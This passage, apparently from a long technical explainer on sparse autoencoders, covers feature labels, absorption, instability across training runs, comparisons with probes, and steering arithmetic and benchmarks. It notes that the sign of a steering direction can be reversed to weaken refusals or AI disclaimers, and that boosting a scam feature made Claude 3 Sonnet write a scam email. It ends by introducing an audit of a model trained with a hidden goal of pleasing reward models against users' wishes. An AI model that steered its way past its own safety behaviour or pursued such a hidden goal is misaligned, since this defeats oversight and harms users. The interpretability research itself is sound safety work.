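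*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects that most activations are weak, so a label based on the strongest ones describes unusual cases. From the published graph, the critique estimates by eye that the bridge label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. Similarly, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers thought meant "God", but that might activate on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no apparent connection.

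How much a label's poor fit to weak activations matters depends on what the label is for. Templeton and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the largest activations have the most influence on the model. A commenter on the critique suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a feature is active at strength 10 on ten tokens about the bridge, and at strength 0.5 on 90 other tokens. The label fits 10% of the activations but 69% of the total strength. The 69% figure is probably fairer for explaining what the model wrote. But if an alarm goes off whenever the feature is active, nine alarms in ten will be false, so 10% is the right figure for that use. The critique makes this point about the feature for mistakes in computer code. Raising the alarm's threshold would remove many false alarms but also miss some real mistakes.

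The cause of the weak activations also matters. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, in which case a weak activation is still informative. Weak activations could also come from interference between overlapping directions, or the label could be slightly wrong. The researchers note that setting very weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, which suggests that the weakest ones carry little information.

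### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers must find examples of the concept without using the feature. Templeton and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they did check the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is encouraging, but an encyclopedia's definition of the bridge is a very easy case.

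Spelling allows a stricter test, because a word's first letter is not open to interpretation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe. In one autoencoder, the feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's responses that are to S words) and recall (the share of S words it responds to), and equals 1 only if both are perfect. If the feature responded only to S words, this score would mean that it missed 32% of them.

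No autoencoder in the study matched the probes. Those with few active features per token tended to have letter features that rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those with many active features tended to miss fewer words but fire on the wrong ones more often. So choosing a different sparsity isn't enough to fix both errors.

### Causal role

To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect. Templeton and colleagues did this with the feature for mistakes in code. When they raised it to three times its usual maximum on a correct program, Claude 3 Sonnet made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. When they raised another feature, which responded to functions that add numbers, the model reported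 that a function that multiplies 1 by 2 returns 3.

These tests are good evidence that the directions can influence the output as the labels suggest, but weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because such large strengths never occur in ordinary use. Setting a feature to zero where it is naturally active tests the label's claim more directly.

Templeton and colleagues also ran that kind of test and found that an active feature can have little effect on the output. They gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how much more likely it was to write "sad" than "happy" next. Then they switched off the active features one at a time. A feature for wanting to be alone and a feature for sadness had the largest effects. The features with the highest average activation included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and another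 for the word "alone", which explained less about the answer. A person who reads only the most active features would therefore understand less about why the model wrote "sad".

A feature's causal role can also be narrower than its label suggests. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A "deception" feature could be active because the model is processing a detective story.

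### Splitting and absorption

Splitting and absorption, the side effects of sparsity that Matryoshka training is meant to reduce, both make a feature less sensitive. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet split into two in the medium dictionary and eleven in the largest. If each of the eleven were active on a different, equal share of the text about the city, someone monitoring only one would catch about 9% of that text.

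Splitting does little harm if the user finds all the pieces. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a small "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To detect such cases, they trained a probe on the best feature, added the next best, and checked whether the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. In the clear cases of splitting they inspected, it rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

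Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature still exists and seems to work. The feature for words starting with S responded to most such words but not to "short", whose first letter was represented by a separate feature for that word. The "short" feature's similarity to the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction as the main feature would have. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did. After they removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

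They reproduced the fault with four artificial concepts that had perpendicular directions. Concept A was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder learned each one perfectly. They then made B occur only with A, still in 5% of inputs. The feature for A stopped responding whenever B was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing A. The decoder vector for B became the sum of the A and B directions. Features like these can still reconstruct every input perfectly, so a low reconstruction error does not rule out absorption.

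Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features absorb the concept together or where the main feature still activates weakly.

### Disagreement between training runs

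An autoencoder begins training with random numbers, which depend on a starting number called the seed. If a model had one true list of features, the seed shouldn't matter much. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and the same text, in the same order, with different seeds.

Each feature from one run was matched with a feature from the other, with no partner used twice, so that the average similarity was as high as possible. Similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two runs on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared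 42% of them. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

Many of these unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in another run responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Someone with only the second run might never learn that the model distinguishes such citations.

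The percentages depend on how researchers train the autoencoders and what they count as a match. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports an overlap of 20% after training on 200 million activations, with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. When the autoencoders made many passes over 12,288 activations, the overlap was below 1%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap after longer training, but less in larger dictionaries. Older ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones, so the TopK design, which fixes shrinkage, seems to make the choice of features more arbitrary.

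Disagreement between runs is less worrying if it affects mainly unimportant features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text, such as particular strings of characters.

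Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different runs can divide the same part of the activation space into different features. For example, in three dimensions, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 to any direction in the other, so none would match under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Yet either set can be used to rebuild every vector in the space.

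The critique of Anthropic's work compared dictionaries of different sizes for Claude 3 Sonnet. It took 22 safety-related features from the smallest dictionary and found counterparts for only 7 of them in the largest. This is weak evidence that the other 15 are missing, because the search covered only the examples Anthropic had published. A commenter gave 80% odds that a proper search would find at least some of them.

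### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a dictionary with perfect labels describes only the part of an activation that it reconstructs. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the squared error was up to 35% of the variance. At that level, the typical error vector is about 0.59 times (the square root of 0.35) as long as the typical difference between an activation and the average. The GPT-4 results show that a model can perform much worse without the part that the dictionary misses.

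If a model's tendency to flatter depends partly on the reconstruction error, the model can flatter while the flattery feature is inactive, and switching the feature off won't remove the tendency. Researchers who test single features often add the error back so that the rest of the model works normally, as Chanin and colleagues did, but this also leaves the model with everything the dictionary missed. Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem, since Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which part of the error could not be broken down linearly.

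### Tests against simpler methods

An ordinary probe is usually better than a labelled feature for detecting a concept chosen in advance. A feature with a flawed label could still be useful if nothing better were available.

The largest test, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), uses 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each question, the researchers ran the text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. They trained one classifier on that activation and another on the strengths of the autoencoder's features. They repeated the comparison with few training examples, with many more examples of one answer than the other, and with some wrong answers in the training data (design as summarised in Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position: Use Sparse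 Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*). The feature-based classifier did not beat the ordinary one in any of these conditions, even though they are where a ready-made list of concepts might help most.

Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with 500 concepts and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They generated texts with and without each concept. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did. Simpler methods were also better at steering.

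Peng and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to this research by lowering the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders. The team announced the decision in March 2025, along with its own negative results on practical tasks. Work on the method continued, and Google released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

The probe's advantage is expected. The autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they omit whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The probe also learns from examples of the concept, whereas the autoencoder's features were fixed before anyone chose that concept. But the comparison assumes that someone knows which concept to look for and has examples of it.

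### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that this assumption explains the negative results. Detecting a chosen concept or steering towards it means acting on a known concept, whereas they argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't tell in advance that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar.

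Movva and colleagues studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, such as asking a language model for ideas directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

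In the other main example, Lindsey and colleagues had a language model write a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". They found that two features were active right after the first line, one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit". The model had apparently planned the rhyme before it started the second line, and further interventions supported this reading. A probe for "rabbit" could have found the same thing, but someone would have had to think of training it.

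Bad labels also do less harm in discovery than in monitoring, because researchers can check a discovery without using the feature. If a feature leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can mark which headlines mention protests and check whether those attract more readers. An absorbed feature that misses some of these headlines might still lead them to the right idea, but a monitor that relies on the same feature has no separate check to catch what it misses.

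The argument fits the evidence fairly well, but it has several weaknesses. The positive results are fewer and less standardised than the 113 detection tasks, and Movva is a joint first author of both the headline study and the paper that defends the method. The headline study's findings were also about headlines rather than the internal workings of a language model. Lindsey and colleagues did study those workings, but with a close relative of the sparse autoencoder.

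The faults described above limit discovery too. A search cannot find a concept that the autoencoder's dictionary lacks, and about a third of the features in Paulo and Belrose's runs appeared in only one run out of nine. A search can still reveal a hidden bias, but finding none is weak evidence that none exists. Running several autoencoders helps, although new runs kept producing features that earlier ones had missed.

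Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the division between known and unknown concepts isn't strict, and cite newer work in which autoencoders do better on known ones. They also mention the objection that the most important problems may involve known concepts, which their argument doesn't refute. Both kinds matter in safety work. Monitoring a deployed model for a listed danger involves a known concept, so a probe is the natural first choice. A list of features is more useful when auditors are checking a new model for problems that nobody has thought of.

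### The dispute over superposition

All of this assumes that researchers need to learn a dictionary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly don't, because the neurons of modern models are already readable. Cammarata had helped promote the opposite view, first with research on image models and then by starting an OpenAI project that in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of a language model's neurons.

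The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

On this account, most neurons that seem to have several unrelated triggers first responded to one idea and then extended to related ones. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. In superposition, by contrast, the concepts that share a neuron need not be related. Cammarata also says that a famous neuron in an image model, which responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape that both have in common.

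*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on a small share of strong activations. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and a description that is too broad would probably still do well, such as "American states" for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

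In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for two topics with little in common, John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John", so a label based on inputs can miss a neuron's role just as it can miss a feature's.

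Critics mostly accept that neurons are more readable than researchers had believed, but they doubt how much follows from this. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its example neurons still seem to have unrelated meanings. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single meaning and on how many weak activations one includes. The same difficulty affects the Golden Gate Bridge label.

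Comparing 90% with the earlier 1.7% is also misleading because the two figures measure different things, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in the newsletter thezvi. A new audit of GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, provides a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools, a more generous standard or both.

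Even if each neuron is readable, a model could have too many of them to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main function.

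Nanda raises a related worry about combinations of neurons, according to Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active with a neuron for socks, even if both labels are correct. Sparse autoencoder labels have the same weakness because they also describe one unit at a time.

The dispute weakens one of the main arguments for sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't settle whether superposition exists. Cammarata's evidence is about neurons, while many autoencoders are trained on the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons that write into a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so even if each neuron had one clear meaning, the directions for many of those meanings would overlap in the residual stream.

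One clear practical advantage of neurons is that nobody has to train a dictionary or worry about its random seed, but they don't remove the need for probes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

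### Relying on a feature list

The evidence needed to trust a label depends on how the label will be used. A monitor requires a sensitive feature, or it will miss cases, and an automatic block also requires a specific one, or it will stop harmless text. Changing the model's behaviour requires evidence that the feature has a causal role. Published labels are usually based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. These passages are good evidence that the feature is specific at high strengths, but they provide little evidence of its specificity at lower strengths, its sensitivity or its causal role.

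These errors affect people with opposite aims in the same way. Someone who switches off the feature for words starting with S, whether to stop a model from using that letter or to disable a rule that depends on it, will fail on the word "short", because the information is in a different feature. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, nobody will find the concept there, even if the model uses it all the time. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks that interpretability poses to safety, and an attacker can be overconfident for the same reasons.

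Someone who alters a model may discover a mistake sooner than a defender who monitors one, because the model's output shows at once whether the change worked. If the monitor flags nothing, the defender can't tell whether the model is behaving well or the feature has missed something. To find out, the defender needs examples of the problem that were collected without using the feature.

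## Adding, removing and reversing a direction

Steering moves an activation along a direction. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, and it explains some of the side effects researchers see when steering real models.

### Four operations

Take an activation x and a direction d, which has length one.

- **Read:** d·x measures how far x points along d and changes nothing.
- **Add:** x + a·d moves the activation by a units along d. A negative a moves it the other way.
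- **Remove:** x − (d·x)·d subtracts as much of d as the reading found, so the new reading is zero.
- **Reverse:** x − 2(d·x)·d subtracts twice as much, so the reading keeps its size but changes sign.

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) is a model's direction for French text and (1, 0) is its direction for Paris. A French text about Paris produces the activation x = (2, 1).

| Operation | Activation afterwards | Reading for French | Reading for Paris |
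|---|---|---|---|
| Read | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Add, with a = 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 3.8 |
| Remove | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reverse | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | −0.4 |

Every operation that changes the French reading also changes the Paris reading. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so moving the activation one unit along the French direction changes the Paris reading by 0.6. Removing the French direction moves the activation −2 units along it, so the Paris reading falls by 1.2, from 2 to 0.8. If the directions were perpendicular, the Paris reading would not change.

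Part of that fall only corrects an inflated reading. The activation (2, 1) is the sum of 1.25 units of Paris and 1.25 units of French, and the Paris reading was 2 because the French part added to it. Subtracting 1.25 units of French would leave (1.25, 0), which is Paris at its true strength. Removal subtracts 2 units because the French reading was inflated too, so it also takes away some of Paris.

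In a model with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions overlap far less. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions typically have an overlap of 0.02, so removing a reading of 2 along one changes the reading along the other by only 0.04. But directions for related concepts can overlap much more, and strong steering magnifies the effect of even a small overlap. Adding ten times a feature's usual maximum shifts the reading along a direction with an overlap of 0.02 by a fifth of that maximum.

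Strong additions also weaken the rest of the activation, and would do so even if all directions were perpendicular. Models usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before a layer uses it. If an activation has length 10 and someone adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, the total has length 31.6, and rescaling it to 10 shrinks the original activation to 32% of its former size.

Removing a direction is gentler than adding one, because it doesn't change activations that have no component along that direction. But removing it at one layer doesn't stop later layers from writing it back into the residual stream.

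### Clamping a feature

People who steer with a sparse autoencoder often clamp a feature, which means setting its strength to a chosen value α on every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. First they encode the activation and store the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Then they replace the feature's strength f(x) with α, leave all the other features alone, decode, and add the stored error back. Everything cancels except the change to the one feature. If its decoder vector is d, with length one, the result is

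new activation = x + (α − f(x))·d

Clamping is therefore a form of addition in which the amount depends on the token. If α equals the feature's current strength, nothing changes, because the stored error is added back. Without that error, clamping would replace the activation with its reconstruction, which can damage a model badly even if no feature is changed, as the GPT-4 results showed.

Clamping a feature to 3 raises it on a token where it was 0 and lowers it on a token where it was 5. Duan (2026) used plain addition instead in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, because the study measured whether steering has consistent effects and a clamp could have pushed different texts in opposite directions.

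Clamping a feature to zero also differs from removal, because it subtracts the strength the encoder computes, while removal subtracts the dot product with d. In the example, the encoder vector (0, 1.25) gives 1 for French and 0 for Paris, so it recovers the true strength of 1.25, and clamping the French feature to zero leaves (1.25, 0) with Paris intact. Clamping is more precise when the encoder is right. But when absorption keeps a feature inactive on a token where its concept is present, clamping it to zero does nothing, while removal still subtracts whatever lies along d.

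### The Golden Gate Bridge and pirate speech

In the best-known steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum strength and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answers that it is an AI and has none, but this time it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". According to Anthropic, it also mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any question. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

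The researchers had labelled these features from texts where the features were active. Steering them in texts where they were inactive still produced effects that matched the labels. But clamping the bridge feature also made the model give an absurd answer in place of a correct one.

Goodfire measured that side effect at a range of strengths. It asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a feature for talking like a pirate, and had Claude rate each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

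| Steering strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few pirate expressions | No errors reported |
| 0.5 | Full pirate speech, with a jump in the rating | Start to degrade above this point |
| 0.6 | Pirate speech | Mostly right, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1.0 | Pirate speech | Many wrong, with distances and speeds in nautical units |
| 1.4 | Pirate speech, still rated highly | All wrong |

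Within a narrow range of steering strengths, the style changed and the facts mostly survived. Goodfire does not know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. One possible cause is overlap between directions. A direction for pirate speech may also point partly towards ships and sea distances, which could explain the nautical units. Rescaling could also contribute. This was one question and one feature, so the exact thresholds mean little for other cases.

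The high rating at 1.4 shows a weakness in how researchers evaluate steering. Claude judged coherence and style, and a completely false answer can have both. Automatic checks for broken text can also miss failures. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that the usual checks, which look for very short outputs and repeated words, reported no broken text in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. The model was repeating whole phrases, which those checks don't catch.

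### What the opposite of a direction means

Reversing a direction is easy to calculate, but the meaning of the reversed direction is less obvious. In the standard designs, a feature's strength is zero or positive. Training uses the bridge feature to rebuild activations on text about the bridge, and leaves it at zero on other text, such as an essay on tax law. Training never uses a negative strength, so it gives the opposite direction no meaning, and there is no obvious concept that is the opposite of a bridge.

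Sometimes a negative strength does appear to produce the opposite of a concept. For example, clamping the code-error feature to a negative value made Claude 3 Sonnet ignore a bug. When Templeton and colleagues also added a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, the model rewrote the program correctly, although they note that this result depended on the details of the prompt. The reversed direction doesn't necessarily represent "correct code". Suppressing the error concept may be enough to explain the result, because a model that gets no signal of an error would also carry on as if the code were correct.

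Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen systematically tested both positive and negative steering strengths. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, one feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added the feature's direction at different strengths while asking questions such as "Are you sentient?", and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer. They also steered a feature for humans creating art, and counted the answers that used philosophical vocabulary. For comparison with the steering strengths, the activations had an average length of about 1,577.

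| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer feature: answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: answers with philosophical vocabulary | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art feature works roughly like a dial, but the disclaimer feature doesn't, because disclaimers disappear at both extremes of strength. At +500, the model often replaced them with musings about being "deep in contemplation". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength contained no repeated phrases, so part of the change was a general breakdown in the model's writing.

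A feature in Gemma 2 2B, whose label also mentioned AI disclaimers, gave a cleaner result. When the researchers subtracted its direction at a strength of 200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, while the share in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%. The text stayed about as varied as usual. Nobody would have predicted the change to "we" from the label. Such clean switches may be rare. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in the Qwen model found no others, although the researchers report that much of the range they searched already produced damaged text.

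A direction can have a meaningful opposite if someone builds it from two sets of texts. The usual method is the difference in means:

d = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B), scaled to length one

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for formal letters and (1, 1) for casual ones. The difference is (2, 0). Subtracting it from the formal average gives the casual average, so the negative direction points towards casual writing.

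The effect of reversing a direction depends on what is in the second set. If set A contains texts about bridges and set B contains ordinary texts, the negative direction leads only towards text that mentions bridges less than usual. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes the difference in means as a two-sided axis that requires labelled examples of both sides. It proposes a sparse autoencoder whose features can take negative strengths, such as one that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

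Two-sided directions are hard to explain in terms of one-sided features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) took steering directions drawn from contrasting pairs of prompts and examined the 100 features that each direction affected most. About 50 had negative values, meaning that the direction worked partly by pushing those features down. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't assign a feature a negative strength, so its description of such a direction leaves out about half of those 100 features.

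### Feature steering against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering a model toward a concept works better than asking it to talk about the concept, which is what most people would do. The test used two sizes of Gemma 2 and the same 500 concepts as the paper's detection tests. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A judge model gave each answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

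The last column adds the detection scores, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| A direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
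| Direction of an ordinary probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting worked much better than the other methods. Steering with features also worked less well than steering with the difference in means, which requires only labelled examples and a subtraction. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This fits the argument by Garg and colleagues that the best direction for reading a concept may not be the one the model uses to write it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose features that detected the concepts better, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

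Later researchers argued that the benchmark had steered with the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output, and shows how to find the second kind. Wu and colleagues had relied on Neuronpedia's labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature. They accepted that poor labels explained at least part of the low score.

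Jørgensen and Hansen made the labels themselves, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags, dropped those with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. In Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better.

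The title of their paper says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", which is more than these results support. The LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts, whereas the new feature scores came from selected features with simple labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. Still, the paper shows that the original benchmark underestimated what well-chosen features can do. Steering nearly matched prompting when scored only on whether the concept was present. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

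Combining many features can work better than using one. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, built directions from up to 100 features to make a model ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these directions worked better than an instruction in the prompt for five of the seven types. The biggest gain was for questions about the scope of a claim, which the model asked 92.5% of the time with steering and 25.5% with the prompt. These are the best results from many combinations of layer, strength and other settings, so they somewhat overstate steering's advantage, but they show that prompting isn't always more effective.

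### Predicting strength and side effects

Finding a good feature and a good strength normally takes many trials. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict the outcome from the autoencoder, and both found that it depends partly on how closely other directions in the dictionary resemble the feature's direction.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with crowded directions needed less strength. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering and 0 is no relation. The relation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and it could be used to rank features but not to predict how much strength each one needed. They attribute the relation to the overlap arithmetic from the French example. If two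 directions have a dot product of *c*, adding *a* units of one also adds about *a*·*c* along the other, and neighbours that promote the same behaviour add to the effect.

The same overlap can also disturb features unrelated to the goal. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently this affected the output and how many other features changed in a later layer. In GPT-2 small, more crowded features tended to disturb more of the others, with a rank correlation of 0.466. So the features that respond to the weakest steering may also have the most side effects. Neither study tested sensitivity and side effects together, and Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

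Duan then used such statistics to choose features in advance. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects than those predicted to be messy, and about 13% fewer side effects for a given effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had about 26% fewer side effects but were no more consistent. In Pythia-70M, only consistency clearly improved. The best predictor also differed from model to model. Such screening can save some trial and error, but it cannot yet guarantee a clean intervention.

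Studying one feature at a time can also miss effects that features have only in combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three nearly perpendicular features in Qwen3-1.7B, all related to how the model talks about minds and wonder. When they subtracted any one of them at a strength of 500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. When they subtracted all three, the model sometimes wrote a recipe with the usual layout but meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

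A bigger total push could explain this. Three perpendicular unit vectors add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.73. These three overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91, and the combined push was 955 rather than 500. The researchers therefore compared it with random directions at a strength of 1,000. The meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, never produced the codes in 360 outputs, but they damaged the text in other ways. Evidently, both the size of a push and the directions it combines matter.

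### The choice of sign

Anyone who can add the direction for French text to make a model write more French can also subtract it, without learning anything new about the model. Removal and reversal don't depend on which way the vector points, because replacing d with −d changes the sign of both factors in (d·x)·d and leaves the product the same.

This also holds for directions that matter to safety. Morise, who also used steering to make a model's answers safer, warns that applying the same direction with the opposite sign may make them less safe. Steering can also produce harmful output without a change of sign. For example, strengthening a feature that responds to scam emails got Claude 3 Sonnet to write one.

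Adding and subtracting a direction are symmetric operations, but their effects may not be opposites. Subtracting a direction that reliably adds a behaviour can have an unexpected effect, such as the switch to "we" in Gemma 2 2B. Khan and colleagues tested only positive strengths, so their results don't show how easily the same features would suppress refusals. Steering can still weaken a behaviour without producing a meaningful opposite. In Qwen3-1.7B, strongly adding or subtracting the direction nearly eliminated the disclaimers, though it also made the text somewhat worse.

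## What known features give to defenders

Developers have used features to search a model for hidden goals, to find out why a model went wrong, to stop it from recognising a safety test, and to make it refuse harmful requests more often while it runs. Features have proved most useful for diagnosis. For the other purposes, a simpler or newer method has often done as well or better.

### Auditing for a hidden goal

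In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which some researchers gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret objective and others had to find it. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and the secret objective was to do whatever the model believed they would score highly, even if it knew that users wouldn't like it.

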